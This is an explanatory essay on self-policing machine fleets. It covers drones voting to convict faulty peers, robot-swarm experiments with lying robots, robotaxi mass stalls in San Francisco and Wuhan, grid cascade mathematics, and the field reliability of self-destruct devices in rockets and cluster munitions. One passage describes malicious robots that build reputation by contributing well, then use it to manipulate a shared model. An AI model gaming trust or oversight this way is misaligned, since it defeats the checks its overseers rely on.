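A hijacked drone can also vote. The table below again uses drone 7's nine observers and five-vote threshold, assuming the honest observers make the same independent mistakes as before. The hijacked observers either all accuse a healthy drone or all refuse to accuse a faulty one.

| Hijacked observers | Chance of convicting a healthy drone they accuse | Chance of convicting a faulty drone they protect |
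|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 89% |
| 4 | 23% | 59% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

Four liars would be harmless if honest observers never erred, but they need only one ordinary error by an honest observer to cause a false conviction, and they can try again at every check. Even two liars make false convictions more than 100 times as frequent.

Zakir and colleagues tested what happens when liars can vote to expel honest robots. About every eight minutes, or sooner if a robot raised an alarm, each robot with voting rights submitted a list of suspects. The swarm expelled any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists. Robots kept their detection methods private so that liars couldn't tailor their behaviour to a published rule. The liars accused the honest robots whose estimates were closest to the average.

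The main defence was a probation period, during which a newcomer had to submit a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten, before it could vote. In the hardest simulations, 12 honest robots faced pairs of liars arriving after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more liars joined whenever the swarm expelled a robot. With a probation of one estimate, the liars gained votes almost immediately and expelled honest robots. At worst, the swarm consisted entirely of liars. Expulsions stayed low because losing honest robots could stall the blockchain.

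With a probation of ten estimates, the share of liars rose to as much as 80% but fell below a third by the end. The experimenters sent in no liars during the last 15 minutes, which gave the swarm time to recover. Trials with eight real robots, one run for each setting, showed a broadly similar pattern.

Probation doesn't stop a patient attacker. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes robots that train a shared model and earn tokens for good contributions. Malicious robots that began by contributing well collected more tokens than the honest robots, especially when there were three or more malicious robots, and could later use those tokens to manipulate the model. Drone 7's hijacker might likewise take over a drone with years of good service and inherit its reputation.

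A hijacker may be able to get a working drone blamed without sending any false reports. If a hijacked drone flies straight at drone 7, drone 7 has to swerve out of its corridor, and nine uncompromised observers will correctly report that drone 7 broke the rule.

### Convicted for flying sensibly

In that last case, the sensors and the votes are all correct, but the rule is at fault. "Stay in the corridor" leaves out the exception that any pilot would take for granted, so a drone breaches it by making way for an air ambulance or going around a crane that wasn't there yesterday. Since every observer applies the same rule, an omission in it affects all the votes in the same way, as a false satellite signal would.

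SkyGrid's patent opens with fictional robots that obey their laws to the letter, with bad results. Machines that judge other machines can make the same mistake. The patent allows for two kinds of rulebook. One accepts only behaviour on an approved list, so it treats anything the list's writers didn't foresee as misconduct. The other accepts whatever isn't forbidden, so it misses any new kind of misconduct. The first will produce many more false accusations against a machine that meets unexpected obstacles every day.

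Experiments have produced convictions of this sort even when no robot lied. In two of Tarapore and colleagues' simulations of flocking, between one and five healthy robots started far from the others and wandered alone for 40 to 120 seconds before they found the flock. The swarm flagged them because they were behaving differently. Zakir and colleagues programmed their robots to suspect collusion when three or more submitted nearly identical estimates. As the swarm closed in on the right answer, honest robots' estimates also became nearly identical, and some of these robots were expelled.

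Whether a breach matters can also depend on where it happens. In simulations of 5 to 20 robots, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that a robot with a failed motor had little or no effect on the others in open space but could block their way in a corridor. A rule based only on the fault would treat both cases alike.

### Better witnesses

Using different kinds of sensors can make a common cause less likely to mislead every observer. Suppose the nine observers also had to convict drone 7 with cameras that take bearings from landmarks such as church towers. The cameras have error rates like those of the first method and a separate 1% chance of misleading all nine observers, perhaps because of low sun. If the two methods fail independently, they will both convict the same healthy drone about once in 10,000 checks. A convicted drone would then be faulty about half the time, up from 1%. The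 gain disappears if both methods share something they depend on, such as a map or image-processing software.

A rooftop radar offers another check. Its position is known from a survey, so it can locate drone 7 without a satellite signal. It can also compare its surveyed position with the one it gets from the satellites. If the two differ by 40 metres, the signal is wrong, and the fleet should disregard every vote based on it. SkyGrid already allows trusted infrastructure devices to vote, and checks like these would be a good use for them. A town would need several radars, with different owners or at least different software, so that nobody could protect a hijacked drone by disabling just one.

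Signed evidence mainly helps against machines that lie. Strobel and colleagues note that a robot can't deny having sent a message that the blockchain has recorded, and that investigators can recover the full record from any one robot, even if most of the others are lost. If an observer signs two incompatible sightings of drone 7 for the same moment, the two messages are enough to discredit that observer without a vote. A fleet could also require accusers to submit their signed camera images, so that others could examine the evidence instead of just counting verdicts. But a signature proves only which key signed the message. A hijacked drone can sign lies with a valid key, and an honest drone will sign a false position if its receiver has been fed a false signal.

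## Whether a response stays safe when many machines make it at once

A single drone landing in a park is a nuisance, but if a false satellite signal causes all 20 drones in a fleet to be judged faulty in the same minute, they may all head for the same park. Engineers usually check a safe state for one machine at a time, assuming that the landing site is free, that an operator will answer, or that other traffic can get past. Twenty machines responding at once can fill the site, overwhelm the operator and block the traffic.

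Many machines have made the same response at once in two robotaxi fleets, and German engineers found that the country's solar panels could do so too. None of these fleets policed itself, since no machine judged or voted on another. They are still good evidence about the response itself, because a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks it whoever or whatever ordered the stop.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

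On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. A Waymo robotaxi treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote operator to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo explained in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced this check early on, out of caution, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

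It worked again for the first few hours. Then, at about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed, Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking cars or calling them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, though some press and official accounts reported the stops as 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

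A queue like this can grow very long even when demand only slightly exceeds capacity. If operators can answer 30 requests a minute and 35 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and a new request will take ten minutes to answer. Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars across the country, the company told city supervisors at a hearing covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times. Smith points out that a poorly managed queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of operators alone would. Robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

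SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's account of the hearing, reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that it had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

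Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for each car taken alone. A car that stops and asks for help when it is unsure is doing what its designers intended, but the designers had not allowed for hundreds of cars being unsure at once.

Waymo's fixes apply to the whole fleet. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. From July 2026, a separate state law required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. At the hearing, Waymo would not tell supervisors how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

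### The lost connection in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on fast ring roads, and other drivers rear-ended several. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours because traffic was passing on both sides.

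A lost connection probably caused the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a broken link more likely than a fault in the driving software. Zhu added that the cars should ideally have pulled over. One passenger told Wang that the car did leave the main carriageway, but only after the in-car emergency call system had responded. If so, that car was physically able to reach a better place but needed permission to go there.

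Officials promised in April to publish their findings. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had restarted in a few outlying districts in August, but that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs. The explanation above therefore comes from press reports and outside experts.

The regulatory response was much broader than the fault. China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles, and three agencies summoned officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out reviews, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze kept every company, not just Baidu, from adding cars or entering new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. A draft mandatory standard,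 completed in June, addresses the cause. It would require cars to handle the situation with their own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

The Wuhan incident is a reason to worry about designs in which machines stop when they no longer receive messages. If a fleet of road vehicles relied on RoboRebound's tokens, a jammer could likewise stop the fleet by blocking them.

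### Solar panels at 50.2 hertz

The third fleet consisted of rooftop solar installations in Germany. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use. Until 2011, German rules required solar installations on the local network to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. When only one roof disconnects, it helps slightly by reducing the surplus.

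By then many German roofs had solar panels. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, an explanation by the country's economics ministry, puts the solar capacity that could have shut down at that moment on a sunny day at about 9 gigawatts. The European grid kept a reserve of 3 gigawatts to cover sudden losses, so a small surplus could have become a shortage of 6 gigawatts within moments, possibly causing a blackout. If the frequency then fell to a second, lower threshold of 49.5 hertz, wind farms and other small plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would disconnect too, just when the grid needed them most.

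Engineers identified this danger by calculation, not from an accident. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum of network engineers, counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings to remove it. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because usually only the larger systems could be adjusted remotely. FNN expected the work to take three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €210 to €560 per installation. It exempted small rooftop systems on family homes.

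FNN considered two repairs. In one, the inverter, which converts a panel's output for the grid, gradually reduces its power as the frequency rises. In the other, inverters still switch off abruptly, but different types do so at different frequencies. A 2012 government ordinance then made the retrofit compulsory. Some 90,000 medium-sized installations were due to be retrofitted by May 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Meanwhile, the ministry prepared a second retrofit, of about 21,000 plants, for the 49.5-hertz threshold.

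A designer could have prevented this by changing one number in a rulebook. By the time anyone noticed the problem, devices using that number had been installed in hundreds of thousands of cellars and attics. The same could happen to a self-policing fleet, since designers will set its vote thresholds and timeouts while the fleet is small.

### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute a shared failure

People often expect a large fleet to be steadier than a small one, because one machine's bad day matters less. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, set out when this fails. They work at the Federal Reserve and are concerned with AI agents built on the same model, but the mathematics applies to drones just as well. They split the harm from machine *k* into a shared part and a part of its own:

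*Lₖ* = *aₖMB* + *ξₖ*.

Here *B* is 1 if a shared shock occurs, which has probability *p*, and 0 otherwise. *M* is the size of the shock, *aₖ* is how exposed machine *k* is to it, and *ξₖ* is bad luck that affects only that machine. In a large fleet the *ξₖ* average out to their mean, *μ*, but the shared shock can't average out because *B* is the same for every machine on any given day.

Nagaraj and Lee measure danger by expected shortfall, the average harm per machine in the worst cases. If those are the worst 1% of days, then *τ* is 0.99. With an average exposure of 1, and *p* no greater than 1 − *τ*, the expected shortfall of a growing fleet approaches

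*Mp*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*.

The number of machines doesn't appear in it.

Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an emergency landing on any day. In one fleet the landings are independent. In the other, a shared defect brings down every drone on the same day. Both fleets have the same number of landings in the long run, but their worst 1% of days look quite different:

| Drones in the fleet | Average share landing, independent faults | Average share landing, shared defect |
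|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.44% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.13% | 10% |

The 10% is an average. The whole fleet comes down on one in ten of those worst days, and nothing happens on the others. With 1,000 drones and independent faults, a town would see more than six landings in a day about once in 30 years, which rescue crews can prepare for. With the shared defect, all 1,000 would land on the same day about once in three years.

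Failures can also spread from one machine to the next. Let *β* be the number of further failures that each failure causes on average. In Nagaraj and Lee's model it is the average number of neighbours a machine can affect, multiplied by the chance of affecting each one. If *β* is below 1, the trouble dies out after a few machines. Above 1, it can spread to a share *S* of the fleet, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*).

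A drone that lands in a hurry might force four neighbours to dodge. If a dodge takes a healthy drone out of its corridor, the other drones may convict it and make it land too. If that happens to one dodging drone in five, *β* is 0.8 and an average of five drones land in all. If it happens to three in ten, *β* is 1.2 and there is a 31% chance that the landings spread widely, in which case 31% of the fleet comes down. At one in two, *β* is 2 and both figures are 80%. A slightly stricter corridor rule could be enough to raise *β* from 0.8 to 1.2.

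These numbers are rough. The formula assumes a very large fleet with random links, while drones mostly affect the ones beside them. Nagaraj and Lee also stress that their parameters are illustrative and do not come from real systems. The threshold at 1 still applies. The calculation should also include the policing itself, since every wrongful conviction that follows from an earlier landing adds to *β*.

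If the fleet is divided into *m* equal groups and nothing can spread between them, a cascade that starts in one place reaches at most *S*/*m* of the fleet. With *β* at 2 and four groups, that is 20% instead of 80%. Drones would need empty airspace between the groups. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an attacker who can start cascades in every group at once can still reach the full 80%.

### Spreading the response out

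German engineers chose to spread the cut-offs. With thresholds spaced evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 hertz, a rise to 50.3 would disconnect about 0.9 gigawatts, well within the reserve, instead of 9. Each machine can also spread its own response by reducing output gradually, as German inverters now do, according to Clean Energy Wire.

Drones could stagger their landings. A landing site that takes one drone every 30 seconds needs ten minutes for 20 of them. If each drone waits for a random period of up to ten minutes, the arrivals will be spread out, with some bunching. Random delays don't require the drones to communicate, which matters if they are landing because the radio has failed. A control centre that still works can schedule arrivals better than random delays can. Waymo, for example, brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

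Staggering the landings gives a hijacked drone more time in the air, and one that draws the longest delay can fly 9 kilometres before it has to land. Staggering therefore suits triggers that probably have an innocent shared cause, such as radio silence, but is a bad idea for a drone that its peers have singled out as compromised. The fleet needs a separate rule for each case, and a hijacker will try to get the staggered landing rule applied.

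### A cap on removals

Another remedy is to limit how many machines the fleet may remove in a given period. Some web services have a similar safeguard in their load balancer, the program that distributes requests among servers. It normally stops using any server that fails its health checks, but if too many fail, it ignores the checks and uses all the servers again.

If ten servers can each handle 15% of the traffic and six are taken out of service for failing their checks, the other four would have to carry 25% each and would be overloaded and fail as well. Also, when most servers fail their checks at the same moment, the check itself may be broken.

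The same inference works for a fleet. If 1 drone in 10,000 is faulty at any moment and faults are independent, three or more of 20 will be faulty together in about one check in a billion. A cap of two would almost never interfere with ordinary policing, and a third conviction would be strong evidence of a common cause. But it would not show whether that cause was in the drones or in the judging, as it was when the false satellite signal misled all nine observers.

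Suppose a bad update really has sent 16 of the 20 drones out of their corridors. A cap of two leaves 14 faulty drones in the air over the town. When a load balancer's cap keeps broken servers in use, some users see error pages, which they would also have seen if there had been no servers at all. That mistake is tolerable for a load balancer but not for the drones, because a faulty drone does more harm than an absent one.

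The harm of landing a healthy fleet has to be weighed against the harm of leaving a faulty one in the air. If false signals cause mass convictions nine times as often as bad updates do, nine in ten mass convictions are wrong. Landing all 20 machines would still be right if leaving faulty ones in the air would do more than nine times as much harm as landing healthy ones. That condition is probably easy to meet for a staggered landing in empty fields, which loses a day's deliveries. It is much harder to meet if the response is to cut the motors over houses. The cap should therefore be tight for responses that people can't undo and loose for those they can. Reaching it should call in a person and move the fleet to a milder response, such as flying slowly and accepting no new parcels.

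An attacker can also use up the cap deliberately. If the fleet can convict only two drones an hour, a hijacker who gets two healthy ones convicted protects the captured ones for an hour.

### Different software, and no need to call home

If four groups of five drones ran different control programs, a bad update to one program would affect only five drones. An attack that worked on one group might fail on the next, which would lower *β*. But somebody would have to write, test and certify four programs instead of one. Using different programs would also make RoboRebound's audits harder, since each drone would have to carry all four to check its neighbours.

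Diversity among the machines does not protect a fleet from a trigger or a bottleneck outside them. Four makes of robotaxi that all sent their questions to the same 70 operators would still have stalled in San Francisco. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that even if every agent runs a different model and has independent faults, the fleet can develop a shared risk when the agents respond to one another more strongly under stress. For example, if drones of four makes all follow their neighbours more closely in bad weather, they might all follow the first one to land.

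The Chinese draft standard removes the bottleneck of queuing for remote staff by requiring a car to cope alone. That would have helped in Wuhan, where at least one car seems to have been able to leave the carriageway. But a car that acts alone depends on its sensors, and the Cruise taxi moved on its own when it should have waited for its remote staff.

Waymo has made its cars somewhat more independent by having them request confirmation from operators less often in a blackout. The company says its cars crossed about 7,000 dark intersections that day without incident. This is reassuring, but 7,000 crossings are too few to rule out a crash in every few thousand, and operators had confirmed some of them. Waymo has in effect accepted slightly more risk at each intersection to block fewer streets, which is probably a good trade given what happened to the ambulance.

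### Taking machines off the road early

The simplest way to have fewer machines respond at once is to operate fewer of them. When heavy rain was forecast for the San Francisco area on 18 November 2026, Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and the water disabled another. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams before the pause. That is far fewer than in the blackout, but the two events differ too much to prove that the smaller fleet was the reason.

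Five days later Waymo went further and stopped the whole service from 4 a.m., before more storms and very high tides arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Passengers lost their taxis in the week of a national holiday, but this was easier to bear because city officials were asking people not to travel anyway.

All this depends on a forecast. Koopman told Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), that the blackout was a preview of what an earthquake would do. An earthquake would come without warning, with the full fleet on the road, and jamming also comes without warning. For those events, an operator can only cap in advance the number of machines out together, at a level that the landing sites, road shoulders and people answering calls could handle in a single afternoon.

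## How well self-destruction has worked in practice

A fleet can correctly identify a misbehaving drone and order its destruction at a safe moment, but the destruct device can still fail. These devices are hard to test because each full trial uses one up. Rocket builders and arms manufacturers have still promised very high reliability, and both industries now have field records to compare with those promises.

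### What it takes to prove 99.9%

American launch rules require a rocket to have a "highly reliable" flight safety system if a failure could hurt many people. The system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning engineers should be 95% confident that it will work at least 999 times in 1,000.

Suppose they tried to show this simply by firing copies of the system. If its true reliability is *R*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is *Rⁿ*. A system that only just reached 0.999 should get through the whole series no more than 5% of the time, so

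0.999*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The engineers would need 2,995 trials without a failure. At one a day, that would take more than eight years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4,740. Each realistic trial would also use up a rocket tank.

Regulators therefore accept other evidence. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on less critical launches, sets a design target of 0.9 reliability at 95% confidence, which 29 trials without a failure would demonstrate. Even for this target, the FAA proposes to accept a system without such trials if the builder follows the agency's design rules, tests the components under conditions harsher than those expected in flight and checks the whole system before launch.

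Redundancy makes such targets more believable. If a rocket has two separate firing circuits that each work 97% of the time and fail independently, both fail 0.03² = 0.0009 of the time, for a combined reliability of 0.9991. Showing that one circuit reaches 97% takes 99 trials without a failure instead of 2,995. But if the circuits share a flaw that defeats both once in 200 uses, such as an explosive charge too weak for the tank, adding more circuits can't raise the reliability above 0.995.

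### The Starship that stayed in one piece

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket left its planned path after lifting off from Texas, and its onboard safety system issued a destruct command. The rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay", according to a letter the FAA sent SpaceX that September. O'Callaghan, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, put the delay at about 40 seconds, during which the 120-metre rocket tumbled in one piece.

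According to SpaceX, all the detonators fired as expected. They should have torn open the tanks and ignited the propellant almost at once. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the tanks took far too long to rupture and that denser air lower down had probably helped break up the rocket. The computer had correctly ordered the rocket's destruction and the command had reached the explosives, but they weren't powerful enough.

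A human safety officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, a NASA official told O'Callaghan, while an onboard computer takes milliseconds. The 40-second delay with Starship's charges was about ten times as long as the time the computer had saved. An impact point moving at 2 kilometres a second, as in the earlier example, would travel 80 kilometres in 40 seconds, far beyond the 6 kilometres that the designers allowed for. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico by then, and nobody was hurt. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, said it could have killed people if it had headed in a different direction.

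The FAA's letter listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. WNYC's *A 'successful failure'* reported that SpaceX fitted larger explosive charges before the next flight in November 2023. On that flight, a leak in the upper stage caused fires, and the engines shut down. The safety system then detected a broken mission rule and activated the charges, "leading to vehicle breakup", according to a SpaceX statement quoted in Neowin's *SpaceX details Starship's feisty mid-flight explosion after FAA closed mishap investigation*.

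Other failures had nothing to do with the explosives. O'Callaghan reports that a safety officer ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in May 2017 after losing contact with the rocket. The company later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment. In China in 1996, a Long March rocket veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a destruct system, but according to a retired US Air Force officer, officials chose not to use it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

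### Debris over the Caribbean

Three of Starship's five flights in 2025 ended in explosions at unexpected points, but not all of these were acts of self-destruction. In January, the upper stage caught fire and lost contact with the ground. The safety system then triggered automatically and the stage broke up as the system's designers expected, according to a SpaceX statement in FOX 35 Orlando's *SpaceX Starship explosion*.

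It is less certain that the self-destruct system caused the March explosion. Dinner (2025) reported in *SpaceX reveals why its Starship Flight 8 Ship exploded* that losing contact triggered the system. SpaceX, quoted in The Space Bucket's *We Now Know Exactly What Caused The Loss of Starship Flight 8*, said the system was "expected" to have fired. The company seems to have inferred this from the loss of contact. In May, both the booster and the upper stage blew up, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica doesn't attribute either explosion to a destruct command.

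The repaired system worked in November 2023, in January 2025 and probably in March 2025. Three successes in three attempts are encouraging, but they show only, at 95% confidence, that its reliability is above 37%. Most of the case for its reliability still comes from design and component tests.

A destruct system leaves debris even when it works. ProPublica found that at least 11 planes were in the airspace the FAA closed after the January explosion, and that they took up to 15 minutes to clear it. The FAA kept the area closed for another 71 minutes. One plane from Madrid with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel while waiting, so its pilot declared an emergency and crossed the debris zone to reach San Juan. Pieces landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car, but nobody was injured.

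In March the FAA warned pilots before the launch, and at least five planes were in the danger zones when the rocket exploded. RNZ (2025) reported that the explosion disrupted about 240 flights. Of these, 171 left late, 28 diverted and 40 waited in the air for an average of 22 minutes. For the May launch, the FAA closed a 1,600-nautical-mile corridor in advance and required SpaceX to fly outside peak hours.

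Sources disagree about how much danger the planes were in. Aaron Boley, who studies the risk that space objects pose to aircraft, told ProPublica that 300 grams of debris could destroy a plane. According to FLYING, SpaceX denied a report of an extreme safety risk in January and said the debris had stayed within areas agreed beforehand. Outsiders can't easily check this. Vogell and Philip (2026), in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, found that the company had used tourists' videos to help count and track the pieces, and that the FAA refused to release information showing where they fell. ProPublica also reported that the agency issued its first safety alert about rocket debris and aircraft in January 2026.

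The disruption can't all be blamed on the destruct command, because the January rocket was already on fire and out of contact and would probably have come down in pieces anyway. But the FAA could warn pilots, who could then turn away. If a charge blew up drone 7 above other drones' corridors, debris from that height would reach those corridors within a few seconds. Drones that dodged it could set off a cascade of convictions.

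### A bomblet with a second chance to explode

Self-destruction has been tried far more often in munitions than in rockets. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many small bombs, or bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people years later. Israel Military Industries developed the M85, a bomblet weighing about 300 grams, to reduce this problem. If it doesn't explode when it hits the ground, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later.

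Several manufacturers and governments claimed that tests of bomblets like the M85 showed failure rates below 1% or 2%. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%, although published Norwegian and British tests found rates above 1%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines how the bomblet performed in southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006.

They began with 107 reported strike sites that contained either the M85 or an almost identical bomblet without the self-destruct device. They confirmed the M85 at 19 of these sites and studied six in detail, four of which a clearance team searched both on and below the surface. The Israeli army had not disclosed how many shells it fired, so the researchers counted the empty shells and the parts that had dropped off them. Each shell had carried 49 bomblets. Three sites gave firm results:

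| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | at most 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that makes 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or nearly 11%. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four.

The sample is small, and bomblets from the same shell may fail for the same reason. It is also biased, because a strike that left no duds would never have been reported. The average for all M85s in Lebanon could therefore be lower than 10%. But this bias isn't enough to make the 1% figure plausible. If bomblets failed independently 1% of the time, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. One site like CBU 601 Alpha would be expected only if Israel had fired about five million M85s. The clearance authorities estimated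 that it fired four million bomblets of all types, and M85s were a small part of that.

King and colleagues also left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, which lowered their figures. Three such shells at CBU 601 Alpha left 43 duds among 147 bomblets, a rate of 29%. Conditions in Lebanon also favoured a low dud rate, with well-stored ammunition, professional gun crews and mostly hard ground.

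### Why the backup failed as well

The M85 bomblet's self-destruct delay shares weaknesses with the impact mechanism it backs up. The shell carrying the bomblets spins in flight and throws them outwards when it opens. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls in the wind and unscrews a striker, which frees a small slide. The spin pushes the slide into the armed position and drives a pin into the material that lights the delay. On impact, the striker should hit the detonator. If that doesn't set off the bomblet, the delay should fire the same detonator 15 seconds after it was lit, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

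Neither method works if the slide sticks or the detonator is damaged. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before the bomblet was armed, when the backup could not yet work. They found fuzes crushed by neighbouring bomblets on the way out of the shell, ribbons torn off in collisions and fuze parts broken by the spin. Shells fired with more propellant spun faster and left more duds.

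Tests missed much of this. Crews normally fired onto hard ground, where the impact mechanism worked well and the backup was rarely needed. A test programme can also prevent the mistakes that tired or frightened soldiers make, and may use ammunition that hasn't spent years in storage. A delivery company testing drone 7's destruct charge on a bench would miss similar problems. The company would need to test the charge after months of vibration and rain, in a drone that was spinning or already damaged, because those are the drones the charge would have to destroy.

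### Mines with a time limit

Treaty rules for mines address the shared weakness by requiring a second safeguard of a different kind. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

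A mine self-deactivates when it permanently runs out of something it needs, such as battery power. Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be intact after a month, but by the fourth month at most one may still be able to explode when somebody steps on it. If self-destruction and self-deactivation fail independently, self-deactivation has to work for 99% of those 100 mines. A battery can do this more dependably than a second explosive mechanism because it runs down whether or not anything else works. But deactivated mines still contain explosive, so clearance teams have to treat them as live.

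The US General Accounting Office's 2002 report, *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War*, found that American forces used about 118,000 mines in the 1991 war, nearly all of them self-destructing. A contractor that cleared one sector of Kuwait reported well over a thousand that had failed to self-destruct. The Defense Department claimed a failure rate of only about one in 10,000, which implies about 12 failures in the whole war.

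The true rate of self-destruction failure was therefore probably at least a hundred times what the department claimed. But a thousand or two failures out of 118,000 mines is only 1% or 2%, well within the 10% that the treaty later allowed, although failures in the other sectors would add to the total.

### Fewer duds or none

Governments that keep such weapons argue that a device that usually works is much better than none. An ordinary mine can remain dangerous for decades, while nearly all of the Gulf War mines seem to have destroyed themselves. Clearance authorities in Lebanon considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets used there, most of which were older American types without a self-destruct device. At that rate, 1,000 bomblets would leave about 250 duds, compared with about 100 from 1,000 M85s.

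Lithuania made a similar argument in 2024 when it gave notice of its withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the treaty that bans most of these weapons. It said newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms "minimize humanitarian concerns".

In a notice accompanying the September 2025 re-release of its study *M85* (2007), Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bomblets, says that no new cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions. It also argues that a low failure rate doesn't help much when so many bomblets are fired. Even at 1%, the bomblets fired into southern Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

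The two sides are partly answering different questions. The devices probably do reduce the number of duds, though King and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the M85's advantage came from self-destruction and how much from better construction. It would be fairer to compare the M85 with the almost identical Israeli bomblet that lacks the device. The critics are right that the makers' figures were far too optimistic, and anyone who relied on those figures to decide whether people could safely return to their fields would have been badly misled.

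The argument about scale is weaker for a delivery fleet, which might have to destroy a few drones a year instead of thousands in a day. At a failure rate of 10%, it might be left with one dud every few years. But the fleet has a different problem of scale, because all its healthy drones would carry charges too.

### What munitions can't tell a fleet

Every M85 should explode soon after it lands, and a mine's timer runs down regardless of who is nearby, so nobody has to decide that a particular one is at fault. These records therefore show how often the self-destruct mechanism works once triggered, but not how well a fleet would choose when to use it.

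The chance of destroying a faulty drone is the chance that the vote convicts it multiplied by the chance that the charge then works. In the earlier example, nine honest observers convicted a faulty drone 99.9% of the time. If the charge works 90% of the time, the fleet will destroy about 90% of the faulty drones it tries to judge. A more reliable charge would raise that figure a great deal more than a more accurate vote, which would barely change it.

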